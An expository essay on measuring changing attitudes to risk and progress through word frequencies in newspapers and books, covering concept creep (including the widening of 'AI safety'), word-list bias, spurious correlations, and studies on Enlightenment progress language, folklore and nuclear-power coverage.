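A newspaper is closer to its readers than a medical journal is. *The Proliferation of 'at risk' in The Times* (Zinn, 2018) tracks the phrase in the London paper from 1785 to 2009, and Zinn expanded the work into a book, *The UK 'at Risk'* (2019). The articles contain about 6.8 billion words, including 429,831 occurrences of words built on "risk" and 40,541 of the phrase "at risk". The phrase became much more common from the 1960s and 1970s. Early scanning errors probably lower the nineteenth-century counts, but they cannot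 explain a rise that started so late.

The words Zinn found near "at risk" changed more than once. In the first half of the twentieth century, the things at risk were mostly commercial, such as property, capital and sums of money. The exception was "population". Epidemiologists use "population at risk" for the number of people who could catch a disease, which is the denominator when they calculate a rate. A 1937 report on a polluted water supply used the term this way to explain that only about one-twentieth of a borough's residents were exposed.

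From the 1970s, "at risk" spread to groups of people whom the paper presented as vulnerable, especially children and patients. References to patients at risk rose from 34 in the 1970s to 193 in the 2000s. War was the main danger in the 1950s, while child abuse, AIDS, cancer, heart disease and BSE, the cattle disease that can pass to humans, appeared in later decades. "At risk of pregnancy" was common in the 1970s, during arguments over access to the contraceptive pill, and then disappeared from the most frequent phrases.

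Many of these articles made accusations, such as the charge during the hospital disputes of the 1970s and 1980s that striking staff were putting patients at risk. Only about 13 per cent of phrases of the form "put at risk" describe people who endanger themselves. In the rest, the danger comes from other people or circumstances. Zinn sees this language as reflecting a shared norm that nobody should unreasonably put themselves or others at risk.

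This is better evidence of an attitude than anything in the medical journals, because the writer objects to a danger as well as describing it. A growing number of such objections could mean that readers had become less willing to accept risks that others imposed on them, or that the press had more scandals to report. Doctors began to recognize battered children in the 1960s, when X-rays revealed injuries that parents could not explain, but Britons had not approved of such beatings before then. The Times also had more room for opinion and lifestyle articles in later decades. It is a single newspaper with a fairly conservative, middle-class outlook, so its language may not match that of other British readers.

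### Concept creep

The spread of "at risk" from insured property to vulnerable children resembles what the psychologist Nick Haslam in 2016 called concept creep, the gradual widening of words to do with harm. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with bullying. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for deliberate, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone less powerful. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as unintentional or isolated acts. Haslam calls this vertical creep. The word also came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online, which he calls horizontal creep.

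Either kind can make a word more frequent without any increase in the behaviour it originally described. Whether the widening is a sign of lower tolerance depends on its cause. Fearnley and Habli mention a theory that Western societies have become more sensitive to risk and vulnerability and now object to things they used to put up with. If so, creep would be what Burn-Murdoch's argument predicts. They also mention the possibility that people apply the old words to milder cases because severe violence has declined. New technology can widen a word as well, as the internet did when "bullying" came to include bullying online.

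"Risk" shows clearer signs of horizontal creep (spreading to new kinds of harm) than of vertical creep (spreading to milder harms). Skolbekken sorted 325 articles from the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association by hand and found that cancer, coronary heart disease and HIV/AIDS accounted for less than half of the increase in articles on risk. Most of the rest came from many conditions with only one or two articles each. If "risk" had also spread to milder harms, we might expect the words around it to have become more pleasant, but Li and colleagues found that they became less pleasant. This is only a rough test, because an article about slightly raised cholesterol still mentions heart attacks.

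Fearnley and Habli apply the idea to "safety" in research on artificial intelligence. They start from the usual definition in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI researchers and governments have extended the word horizontally to social injustice and human extinction. For example, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms. They argue that the word has also been extended vertically to milder psychological harm, and cite proposals to test whether chatbots damage users' emotional wellbeing.

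They don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. The expansion can make developers consider a wider range of harms and state more precisely which ones they have addressed. It has also caused friction within the field. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

The examples show convincingly that people now use "AI safety" for very different things. They are weaker evidence of a change over time because Fearnley and Habli compare an engineering definition with the language of a different, newer field, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Some of the people they quote may never have used the engineers' definition, so the difference need not be concept creep. Extinction is also an awkward example of a new kind of harm, since death was always central to the old definition, although Fearnley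 and Habli's point is partly about the loss of human control and purpose.

A chart of "AI safety" would have the same problem whichever explanation is right. It would add together articles about self-driving car crashes, hiring discrimination, lonely chatbot users and the end of humanity. The total could triple because three groups of researchers had adopted the label, even if none of them had become more worried.

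### Sorting the senses and counting again

The remedy is to read some of the passages. Skolbekken sorted the Norwegian articles by hand, which shows that one person can do this on a useful scale. A similar procedure would work for "risk" in a general corpus.

The researcher writes down the senses to look for, with an example of each, and then draws a random sample of passages from an early and a late period. COHA suits this because its website shows up to 120 words of context for each occurrence. Each genre's share of the sample should match its share of all occurrences. Two people separately sort the passages by sense without seeing the dates, since a reader who expects modern authors to be anxious may read anxiety into their writing. If the two often disagree, the researcher should refine the definitions before counting the senses.

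The last step is to multiply each sense's share of the sample by the word's overall frequency. In the invented example below, "risk" rises from 50 to 200 per million words between 1965 and 2005, and the readers sort 400 passages from each year.

| Sense of "risk" | Share, 1965 | Share, 2005 | Per million, 1965 | Per million, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or statistical | 20% | 60% | 10 | 120 |
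| Finance and insurance | 20% | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| A danger someone chooses to face | 30% | 8% | 15 | 16 |
| A danger from technology | 10% | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| Any other danger | 20% | 7% | 10 | 14 |

The fourfold rise remains, but medical and statistical uses account for 110 of the 150 extra occurrences. References to deliberate risk-taking have hardly changed in number, although their share of the total has fallen sharply. The uses most relevant to a claim about technology have doubled, a much smaller increase than in the raw count.

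Even the doubling is uncertain, because it rests on 40 passages from 1965 and 20 from 2005. The increase of 5 per million has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4.5, so it barely rules out no change. Sorting 1,600 passages from each year would halve the margin. COHA might not contain that many from the 1960s, in which case the researcher could read all of them and take a larger sample only from the later period. A language model could sort the passages in a bigger collection if someone first checked its answers against hand-sorted passages, separately for old and recent texts.

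"Danger" and "hazard" need the same treatment, because an author who worried about reactors in 1965 may well have written about their hazards.

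## Choosing the words and testing the trend

After sorting the senses of "risk", a researcher still has to decide which other words to count and how to combine the counts. Those choices can reverse the result even when every count is accurate.

### How the word list decides the answer

Suppose a researcher uses four words to track writing about danger. The rates below are invented, but they move in roughly the directions that Li and colleagues found.

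| | Per million words, 1965 | Per million words, 2005 | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 120 | 70 | 0.58 |
| "Fear" | 150 | 110 | 0.73 |
| "Hazard" | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| "Risk" | 40 | 160 | 4.00 |
| Total | 316 | 346 | 1.09 |
| Total without "risk" | 276 | 186 | 0.67 |

The total rises by 9 per cent, while the average of the four ratios rises by 58 per cent. Without "risk", the total falls by 33 per cent. If the researcher left out "fear" instead, because it names an emotion and not a hazard, the total would rise by 42 per cent.

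The total suits questions about attention because it measures how much of the text this vocabulary takes up. It is also the right choice if writers use the words interchangeably. "Danger" and "fear" together lost 90 occurrences per million while "risk" gained 120, so replacement could account for up to three-quarters of the rise in "risk". Common words dominate the total, though, so it would grow by only 2 per cent if "hazard" doubled.

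The average of the ratios is useful for measuring how a typical word on the list changed, since it gives rare and common words equal weight. But it exaggerates increases, because a word can rise by any multiple but cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. If the researcher instead divides the 1965 rates by the 2005 rates and averages those ratios, the average word appears 8 per cent more common in 1965. A geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four ratios, avoids this contradiction and gives a rise of 14 per cent.

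The total without "risk" shows that the conclusion about the whole vocabulary depends on that one word, so the data support a claim about the word "risk" much better than a claim about writing on danger in general. The same could be true of Burn-Murdoch's finding that terms for threats, risks and worries became several times more common. If he averaged ratios, one or two fast-rising words could have produced most of the increase.

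### The dispute over moral words

The best-known argument over such lists concerns morality. In *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue*, Kesebir and Kesebir (2012) predicted that growing individualism would make moral vocabulary rarer in American books, and reported that this had happened over the twentieth century. According to The Lousy Linguist (2013), a blog on language, they took ten synonyms of "virtue" from a thesaurus for one study. For another, they collected 80 words, such as "honesty" and "patience", from websites about virtue, asked people whether each one qualified as a virtue, and kept the 50 with the highest ratings. Of those 50 words, 74 per cent became significantly less common.

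The linguist Mark Liberman objected that this percentage means little without a baseline. If word frequencies drifted at random, about half the words would become less common. In Language Log's *Lexico-cultural decay?*, he had a program pick ten words at random from Dickens's novels, and eight of them were rarer in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first. The first six architectural words he thought of, including "roof" and "cornice", also declined. He suggested that a growing share of technical writing, or of number strings and scanning errors, might lower the frequency of ordinary words. In the genre-balanced COHA, by contrast, "God" became slightly more common from the first half of the century to the second.

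Ten words are a very small sample. If half of all words were becoming less frequent, eight or more of ten randomly chosen words would still decline about one time in eighteen. Some of Dickens's vocabulary was also bound to become dated, and the ten words include "toddling" and "squibs". Liberman's test is enough to show that the Kesebirs needed a baseline, though it does not establish the right one.

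The literary scholar Ted Underwood criticized the choice of words. The Kesebirs asked people today for words about virtue, then searched for those words in books going back to 1901. Homer's "loud-voiced Achilles" was fit to lead because his men could hear him over the battle, but people asked for leadership words today would be unlikely to suggest "loud-voiced". A modern list of risk words could similarly include "exposure" and miss "rashness". Underwood added that a decline in moral words might come from a decline in certain genres, such as conduct books.

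In a comment on Underwood's post, Erez Lieberman Aiden, one of the researchers behind Google's corpus, agreed with the point about word choice. He said his team had focused on dates and people's names partly because these are more stable than terms for abstract ideas. A risk researcher could similarly track names such as "asbestos" or "Chernobyl". Those counts would be easier to interpret, but they would measure attention to particular hazards rather than risk tolerance.

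The trend depends on the dates as much as on the words. Michael Prinzing reanalysed the same 50 virtue words in American books from 1800 to 2022 and found a steep fall in the nineteenth century, no significant change from 1900 to 1999, and a rise since 2000. His results differ from the Kesebirs' partly because the methods differ. The Kesebirs tested each word separately, so "humbleness" counted as much as "love". Prinzing fitted one model per century to the raw frequencies of all 50 words together, so one common word could outweigh many rare ones. The rise since 2000 is no more secure than the Kesebirs' decline, because Google's sources and the share of fiction both changed around 2000.

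The New York Times columnist David Brooks combined the Kesebirs' study with two others to argue that American morality had declined. Language Log's *Ngram morality* (2013) points out that the three studies disagree about what went wrong and when. The economist Daniel Klein examined about 250 years of books and regretted the spread of collective phrases such as "social needs" after 1880, while the psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues started at 1960 and regretted the spread of individualism. Liberman found that the trends Twenge's team reported were much stronger between 1900 and 1960, before the change the team wanted to explain.

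The decline in progress words that Burn-Murdoch reports also begins in the 1960s. If use of those words peaked in that decade, any series that starts then will show a decline. Readers would need to see the previous fifty years to know whether the 1960s were normal or exceptional.

### Better word lists

Researchers can avoid choosing words that suit their argument by using a list that other people compiled for another purpose. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) used 304 terms from a dictionary that psychologists had built to classify moral language. The researchers scaled each term's frequency so that its peak year equaled 100, then averaged the terms in each of six lists. General moral words such as "good" and "evil" declined until about 1980 and then rebounded steeply. The Kesebirs had correlated each word's frequency with the year, a method that cannot show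 such a turning point.

To test whether the words on each list moved together, Wheeler and colleagues also split each list at random and compared the two halves over time. The reliability scores were at least 0.90 for five lists but −0.82 for the list about fairness, where half of the words tended to become rarer as the other half became more common. An average of such a list is hard to interpret. The four danger words above would fail the same test, because no matter how a researcher divides them into pairs, the pair with "risk" rises and the other pair falls.

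Words on a fixed list can still change meaning. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, studied how words on modern moral lists acquired their moral meanings. "Discrimination" once commonly referred to telling things apart and now usually refers to unjust treatment. Its frequency in a moral word count could therefore rise because its meaning changed.

Underwood recommends starting from texts of the period. He cites Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac, who identified groups of words that occur together in nineteenth-century novels and then traced the history of each group. This avoids imposing today's vocabulary on the past, but it can create the opposite bias. A list drawn from books of 1850 will include words that later went out of fashion and leave out their replacements, so the frequency of the listed words will tend to fall over time. A researcher can compile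 one list from each end of the period and check whether the frequencies of both move in the same direction.

Tracking synonyms helps when writers express an old idea in new words. In The New Republic, the linguist John McWhorter observed that "down to earth" became much more popular while "humbleness" declined. Younes and Reips tested synonyms and other remedies on 20 religious words. For each word, they added the first three one-word synonyms in a standard thesaurus, then asked native speakers to rate the synonyms. This method makes the selection less arbitrary, but it would miss "down to earth" because it accepts only single words.

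Inflected forms of the same word can follow different trends. In German books, "eigen" (personal or individual) became rarer, while its more common forms, such as "eigenen", became more frequent. A search for "risk" should therefore include "risks" and "risked".

### Reference words and null models

Another remedy is to compare the chosen words with very common ones, whose frequency should have little to do with attitudes. Younes and Reips found that "the" lost about 20 per cent of its frequency in English books during the twentieth century, while the most common Italian word, "di", gained about 10 per cent. These changes make a 25 per cent fall in progress words since the 1960s less striking, although the periods differ. But dividing every frequency by that of "the" can also mislead. A word that kept the same share of the text throughout the century would seem to gain 25 per cent, because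 1 ÷ 0.8 is 1.25.

Younes and Reips prefer to use about a dozen common words and to put every word on the same scale first. They convert a word's frequency in a given year, w, into a z-score:

z = (w − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ is the word's average frequency over the period and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the frequency varies. They add up the z-scores of the chosen words and subtract the sum for the common words. The table shows how their religious words correlated with the year from 1900 to 2000. A value of −1 would mean a perfectly straight decline.

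| Method | American English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of frequencies | −0.89 | −0.64 |
| Sum of z-scores | −0.88 | 0.24 |
| Sum of z-scores minus common words | −0.49 | 0.51 |
| The same, with synonyms and more common inflections | −0.72 | −0.14 (not significant) |

The American decline appears with all four methods. In Italian books, religious language seems to decline, grow or show no clear trend, depending on the method. Of the earlier studies that Younes and Reips reviewed, only about 3 per cent combined synonyms with any form of standardization.

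Z-scores remove the size of each change. A word that climbs steadily from 6.0 to 6.1 per million gets the same scores as one that climbs steadily from 40 to 160. If the four danger words all changed steadily, the two declines would outweigh the single rise and the combined score would fall. This method is therefore better for testing whether most words moved in the same direction than for measuring how much more people wrote about danger.

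A null model answers Liberman's objection more directly. The researcher draws perhaps 1,000 random sets of words that resemble the chosen ones in frequency, part of speech and age, and runs the same calculation on each set. If use of the progress words fell by 25 per cent and 300 of the random sets fell at least as much, the decline is ordinary. If only five did, the decline is unusual, though the cause may not be a change in attitudes. The random sets should also match the chosen words in how common they are in fiction and in science. The null model in the dispute over cognitive distortions was weak because it lacked this matching.

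The Kesebirs later used a simpler comparison. *A Growing Disconnection From Nature Is Evident in Cultural Products* (2017) reports that references to nature have declined since the 1950s in novels, song lyrics and film storylines, while references to the human-made environment have not. The decline is therefore less likely to be part of a general drop in descriptions of physical surroundings. A study of progress words could use a similar comparison, perhaps with words for tradition and the past.

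Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, use many time series to estimate how far and in which direction a typical one moves from its current position, then look for movements that would be very unlikely under that model. In Google's books, they found that the typical behaviour of words changed around 1980. A baseline from earlier decades could therefore make ordinary changes since then look exceptional. They also caution that a movement is unusual only relative to the model and does not identify an outside cause.

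Comparing several languages provides a further check, since a quirk of English should not appear in Italian. *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2024) reports that morally universal language became much rarer between 1800 and 2000 in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian books. Six declines are better evidence than one, but they are not six independent confirmations, because all the data come from Google.

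### Why unrelated trends correlate

Burn-Murdoch also needs to connect the decline in progress words with slower growth. Two unrelated series can correlate strongly just because both have a trend.

Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer (2016), in *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level*, measured the variety of vocabulary in eight of Google's collections. In most of them, variety rose closely with the country's population. Variety correlated about as well with average sea level, so the correlation with population does not by itself show that more speakers create more words.

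A correlation coefficient depends on whether two series tend to be above or below their averages at the same time. A rising series is mostly below its average in the early years and mostly above it in the late ones, so two rising series are on the same side of their averages in most years, whatever they measure. When Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer generated 10,000 random series with an average upward trend, 5,432 of them had a correlation above 0.75 with sea level.

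This can happen even when neither series has a built-in trend. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step, so the series can drift far from its starting point by chance. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, cite a calculation that correlations between two long, independent walks have an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Correlations above 0.5 or below −0.5 are therefore common.

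More data does not solve the problem. Zhu and Xie simulated pairs of random walks and applied a measure that can also detect curved relationships. The measure averaged about 0.5 with both 50 and 5,000 observations. They also proved that a common significance test, which shuffles the order of one series and recalculates the result, will almost always give a significant result for long walks that are unrelated. The test fails because shuffling destroys the gradual drift, which a null model for a word trend has to keep.

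A better method is to compare changes from one year to the next. When Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer did this, no correlation between vocabulary and either population or sea level was above 0.10. The correlation between the variety of words in German books and the population of China fell from 0.89 to 0.10. Researchers using this method should turn off smoothing in the Ngram Viewer, because averaging neighbouring years makes each point partly repeat the one before.

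Yearly changes, however, can show only whether growth tends to slow soon after progress words become unusually rare. If a change in culture took thirty years to affect invention, the test could easily miss it.

Some researchers look for delayed effects by comparing one series with earlier values of another. *Performative planning creates a values mismatch between wildfire plans and community needs* compares the words in community wildfire plans with Google's frequencies for the same year and each of the four years before. It treats a correlation as meaningful if P, the chance of finding one at least as strong between unrelated series, is below 0.1. Five independent comparisons at that threshold would have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The paper's five comparisons overlap, which lowers this figure, but trends in the data could raise it considerably.

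### Did the words change before growth did?

Burn-Murdoch's case for the past sixty years consists of one long fall in the use of progress words and one long slowdown in growth. Most of each year's figure carries over from the year before, so the sixty annual pairs of figures are close to a single observation. If use of these words had been equally likely to rise or fall regardless of growth, it would still have had an even chance of falling during the slowdown, as the theory predicts.

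Many other things changed over the same period. Populations aged, and services replaced manufacturing in much of the West. Either change could have slowed growth. Slow growth could also have changed what people wrote, since authors in a slow-growing economy have less progress to write about.

Comparing Britain with Spain is better than studying Britain alone, but Burn-Murdoch chose Spain because it fell behind. The Dutch Republic would be a harder test, because it was rich and scientifically active in the seventeenth century but industrialized later than Britain. The data also match Britain better than Spain. Google has a separate collection of British books, but as Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer mention, its Spanish collection includes books from Latin America. A later rise in "progreso" might partly reflect what people wrote in Mexico or Argentina.

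Burn-Murdoch's strongest point is that in both countries the language changed before growth accelerated, which makes it less likely that growth alone caused the change. But an earlier development could have caused both. Burn-Murdoch's column describes the economic historian Robert Allen's rival theory that Britain's commercial success in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries raised wages and lowered energy costs, giving manufacturers a reason to mechanize. If successful merchants also bought more books about improvement, Allen's theory would predict the same order of events, with the vocabulary changing before industry took off.

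The order also depends on how a researcher dates an upturn. Dating it from when a word has doubled in frequency can give a much later date than dating it from the first sustained rise, especially with so few early books. Smoothing can also move the date. With a smoothing of 10, a jump in 1700 begins to lift the curve in 1690. This could not create a gap of two centuries between countries, but it could change whether words or growth appear to rise first within one country when the two dates are close.

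### What a stronger test would need

A stronger test would compare many places. Broadstreet recommends local newspapers, which cover local events for local readers, and describes a study of the American South by Sebastian Ottinger and Max Winkler. In the 1890s the Populist Party, which had both Black and white supporters, threatened the landowners who dominated the Democratic Party. After the 1892 election, racist propaganda increased only in newspapers affiliated with the Democrats. A general change in language or printing would have affected the other papers too. The study also found that the propaganda increased the Democrats' vote share in later elections.

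A similar design could test whether gloomy language slows growth. Suppose a newspaper chain buys the local papers in 40 towns and makes their coverage of technology more pessimistic, while papers in 60 similar towns stay as they were. The effect on new businesses is

(after − before in the 40 towns) − (after − before in the 60 towns)

If new businesses fall from 10 to 8 per 1,000 residents in the first group and from 10 to 9 in the second, subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of −1 per 1,000. The national slowdown affects both groups, so the subtraction removes it. The researcher would still have to check that the two groups had followed similar trends before the sale, because a chain might buy papers cheaply in towns that were already declining.

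The researcher should also commit to the method before looking at the results. Three possible word lists, five ways of combining the words, three starting dates and two editions of Google's data make 90 possible trends, and almost any theory will probably fit at least a few of them. Publishing a plan beforehand would commit the researcher to one combination, the baseline and the expected delay.

A good test would also state which results would count against the theory. If pessimistic language slows growth, growth should slow most in the countries where progress words decline most, after allowing for shocks that hit every country. The words should also decline before growth slows. If growth consistently slowed first, that would be evidence that authors were describing a slowdown that had already begun.

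## Text studies designed to measure attitudes

*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026), the study that inspired Burn-Murdoch's column, analysed 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. It tests Mokyr's theory, which rests mainly on the writings of leading thinkers. Because the people who built and improved machines were mostly artisans, the economists looked for belief in progress in a much wider range of books. The study compares different kinds of book from the same period, which gives it an advantage over a chart of a few words across all books. Such a chart can shift because science makes up a growing share of the books, but that growth cannot by itself make scientific books more enthusiastic about progress than religious books of the same date.

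### Sorting books by their language

In a draft from May 2024, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues describe how they took word counts for each volume from HathiTrust, ignoring word order, and reduced related forms such as "played" and "player" to a single root. They then used a topic model, the kind of program Li and colleagues applied to "risk", to find 60 groups of roots that tend to occur in the same volumes.

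The economists then chose three topics to represent each of three categories. Engines, chemistry and geometry represent science, while law, government and trade represent political economy. The religion topics contain words such as "church", "Christ" and "faith". A program ranked combinations of topics by how often they occur together, but the economists decided how many categories to use and which topics to exclude. They got similar results with four or five categories.

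They placed every topic between the three categories according to how often it shared volumes with each category's topics at around that date. A volume's science score is the sum, over all topics, of

topic's share of the volume × topic's science share in that year

Suppose a book on steam pumps takes 70 per cent of its vocabulary from a topic on engines and 30 per cent from one on trade. In that year the engines topic counts as 80 per cent science, 15 per cent political economy and 5 per cent religion, and the trade topic counts as 10 per cent science, 85 per cent political economy and 5 per cent religion. The book's science score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59 per cent. The same calculation gives 36 per cent for political economy and 5 per cent for religion.

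These scores depend partly on other books. If most books that discussed anatomy in 1700 also discussed God, a purely anatomical book from that year would get a fairly high religion score even if it never mentioned God.

The progress score is simpler. In slides for a March 2024 talk, Almelhem, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) define it as the share of a volume's words that are progress words. These are "progress", "advance", "amelioration", "betterment", "improvement", "rise", "stride" and a few related forms. They took synonyms from a modern thesaurus, then removed words with obvious double meanings and any not in use before 1643, the year they give for Newton's birth. Without that last step, the scores would have been biased towards later books.

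They also gave each volume an industrial score, using words from the indexes of a five-volume handbook of machinery published between 1877 and 1903. Words that appeared more often in the indexes counted for more.

### Where the progress words were

Books written almost entirely in the language of science were roughly neutral about progress. Progress words were concentrated in books that mixed science with political economy. A treatise on draining farmland that also discussed rents could be one example. Within that group, books with more industrial vocabulary used more progress words. This fits Mokyr's theory well, because he emphasized the practical use of knowledge.

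The pattern held in many checks. The economists reran the analysis with 80 topics instead of 60, without averaging over neighbouring years, and without books from before 1650. They also replaced their progress list with one based on an early dictionary. When they compared HathiTrust's holdings with a catalogue of books printed before 1801, they found that HathiTrust has relatively fewer religious works, mainly because the catalogue includes sermons and other short-lived publications.

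None of these checks tests what the progress words mean in context. In writing about money, prices "rise" and merchants "advance" a loan. "Improvement" was a standard term for making farmland more productive. All three words would appear often in books on political economy even if the writers had no faith in human progress. These uses could explain part of the concentration, and reading a few hundred of the passages would show how much.

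The economists mention other possible causes, including the growth of universities and a shift among authors from Latin to English. The shift matters because the economists excluded books in Latin. If scholars wrote their most technical science in Latin until the eighteenth century, the early English books would be unrepresentative of scientific writing, and science in English would seem to change as scholars switched languages.

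### Why the date of the split moved

The economists also studied when the language of science separated from that of religion, and their answer changed between versions of the paper. The drafts gave different dates even though they all used the same 173,031 works. The published article covers about 91,000 more works, but that cannot explain the differences among the drafts.

| Version | Date in the summary | Date in the detailed results |
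|---|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | 17th century | Trend starts in the early 18th century, and overlap thins after 1750 |
| March 2024 slides | 18th century | Overlap thins between 1750 and 1800 |
| May 2024 draft | Late 17th century | Trend starts in the early 18th century |

The introduction to the December draft by Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2023) says that the languages of science and religion had little overlap by the middle of the seventeenth century, but the published article gives the middle of the eighteenth. The earlier date is hard to reconcile with the December draft's own results, which show that books classed as science still used about 40 per cent religious language in 1700 and only 10 per cent by 1850. The May draft also cites a study by Peter Grajzl and Peter Murrell of 57,863 works from 1530 to 1700, which found no sign that the language of science had become secular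 by then. The economists therefore most likely changed the date in their summary to match results they already had.

Rubin, one of the four economists, announced a "massively updated version" on social media. Their other changes included standardizing old spellings and removing "sin", according to Famous quotes' *Enlightenment Ideals and Progress in Science, Religion* (2025), a blog post that summarizes the version with 264,443 works. In the drafts, "sin" was a characteristic word of both a religion topic and the geometry topic, where it presumably stood for "sine".

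A more serious problem of this kind affected the drafts' religion scores. One of the three religion topics begins with "hath", "fame", "religion", "men" and "shew", and also includes "doth" and "tho". These look more like old-fashioned English than religious vocabulary, and "fame" is probably "same" with its long s misread as an f. Any book from 1700 would have scored as partly religious because of its spelling and typeface. When the economists plotted 12 famous books, including well-known religious works, Newton's *Principia* had the highest religion score. They attributed this to the religious language of early science, but it should have made them suspicious of the measure.

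Fixing these faults should make early science look less religious, which would move the split earlier. The published date for the split is later than the one in the drafts' summaries, so the fixes probably don't explain the change. But if the eighteenth-century split still appears after the fixes, it is better evidence than the drafts contained.

The new dates matter for Burn-Murdoch's argument because his column appeared a month after the December draft. The draft's summary also dated the link between industrial books and progress words to the seventeenth century, but the published article dates it to the eighteenth. The later date leaves much less time between the change in language and the start of industrialization, which makes it harder to rule out that early industry changed what people wrote.

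The published version is good evidence about which books linked knowledge with improvement, but even that version does not measure risk tolerance, or how much danger anyone would accept for the sake of improvement. A very cautious man could have written an eighteenth-century manual that described a pump as an improvement because it kept a mine from flooding. The study also stops in 1900.

### Folklore and willingness to take risks

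To measure attitudes to risk, researchers need to compare texts with evidence from outside them. Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue made such a comparison in *Folklore* (2021), using a catalogue of oral traditions compiled by the anthropologist Yuri Berezkin. The catalogue records which of 2,564 story elements, or motifs, occur in the traditions of 958 societies.

"Folklore" (Michalopoulos and Xue, 2021) classifies stories about competitions and challenges by whether taking part helped or harmed the characters, then compares each group's stories with modern evidence on its members' attitudes. People whose ancestors told more stories in which challenges end badly were more risk-averse and less entrepreneurial. The pattern held across countries and among the children of immigrants. The comparison among immigrants' children is the most useful because they grew up in the same country,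 under the same laws and in the same economy, but inherited different stories.

This measure comes much closer to risk tolerance than a count of the word "risk" does, since each story shows someone accepting a danger and what came of it. But it doesn't separate tolerance from perceived risk. A child who hears that challenges usually end in disaster may grow up willing to accept a one-in-ten chance of failure but convinced that the real chance is one in two. The measure also compares societies rather than periods. Nobody knows when most of these stories took their present form, so they cannot show whether a society became more cautious after 1960.

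### Reading what the computer counted

The economic policy uncertainty index is a good model for checking a count in dated text. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis introduced it in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). They searched ten large US newspapers from recent decades for articles that contained a word for the economy, the word "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and a policy term such as "Congress", "deficit" or "regulation". They divided each newspaper's monthly count of matching articles by its total number of articles that month, so printing more articles did not by itself raise the index.

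Their team also read about 12,000 articles and judged whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The researchers used these judgements to choose the policy terms that produced the fewest errors. The index based on human reading correlated with the computer-generated index at 0.86 in quarterly data from 1985 to 2012 and at 0.93 in annual data from 1900 to 2010.

A similar audit would greatly improve a historical index of risk. Readers could judge whether each article discusses a danger from technology, and the researcher could keep only the search terms that find such articles reliably in every decade. The researcher should also report the error rate for each decade, because the computer's count can increasingly exceed the readers' count while still correlating closely with it. If the computer found 10 per cent too many articles in 1960 and 50 per cent too many in 2000,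 the two counts could still rise and fall together.

The audit shows that the newspapers wrote about policy uncertainty, which is a form of attention. To check whether anyone was uncertain, Baker and colleagues had to look beyond the newspapers. Their index correlated at 0.58 with the VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to move. An index of writing about technological danger would need a similar outside measure. A stock market index would be a poor measure of risk tolerance, since share prices can become more volatile when investors simply learn bad news.

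### A dictionary of threats

Virginia Choi and colleagues built a broader measure in *When danger strikes* (2022). They used word embeddings to compile a dictionary of 240 words that appear in contexts similar to those of "threat", then tracked these words in more than a century of American newspapers. The words became more common during wars, natural disasters and epidemics. More threatening language was also associated with tighter social norms, higher approval of sitting presidents, lower share prices and less innovation.

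The link with innovation resembles Burn-Murdoch's theory, but the evidence for it comes mostly from comparing national series over time. A war can increase threatening language in newspapers, raise support for the president and divert engineers from civilian inventions without changing how much risk people would accept. The index's agreement with wars and epidemics suggests that the dictionary mainly measures the dangers people faced or read about. In a study of tolerance, such an index would be most useful as a control. If newspapers in two decades contained equally threatening language but people in the second decade supported much stricter limits on the same technology, a change in tolerance would be a more plausible explanation.

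### Local newspapers as evidence of local attitudes

Comparing towns through their newspapers works only if the papers' language reflects local culture, as Winkler argues it does in a paper that Broadstreet quotes. His study with Ottinger of racist propaganda in the South shows the limits of that argument, because the increase of propaganda in Democratic papers reflected what owners and editors wanted readers to believe at least as much as what readers already thought.

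Votes can help show whether newspaper coverage reflects public opinion. In June 1976, Californians rejected Proposition 15, which would have restricted nuclear power plants, by about two to one. A researcher could score articles about nuclear power in each county's newspapers from the previous year, leaving out those about the campaign, and compare the scores with the county's vote. If hostile coverage predicted votes for restrictions, local newspapers would be a reasonable guide to opinion on nuclear power in places and years without a vote. They would still be a weaker guide to risk tolerance, because a voter could support restrictions out of distrust of the electricity companies or because the county had no need for another plant.

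### Nuclear power in the news and in the polls

*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, is the classic comparison between coverage of a dangerous technology and public opinion. It analyses American television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 onwards. Gamson and Modigliani identified "interpretive packages" rather than counting individual words. Each package is built around a central idea about what is at stake. In the "progress" package, nuclear power is a test of society's commitment to technological development. In "runaway" it is a force that people have unleashed and can no longer control, and in "devil's bargain" it is a real benefit with a terrible price.

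The progress package dominated until the late 1960s. When a reactor near Detroit suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, the accident received little coverage. After the accident at Three Mile Island 13 years later, reporters had several rival packages and used them heavily. The same kind of event can thus produce very different amounts of text, depending on which ideas are already in circulation. The small number of articles about nuclear danger in the 1960s does not prove that the public accepted the danger, because many people may not have known about it.

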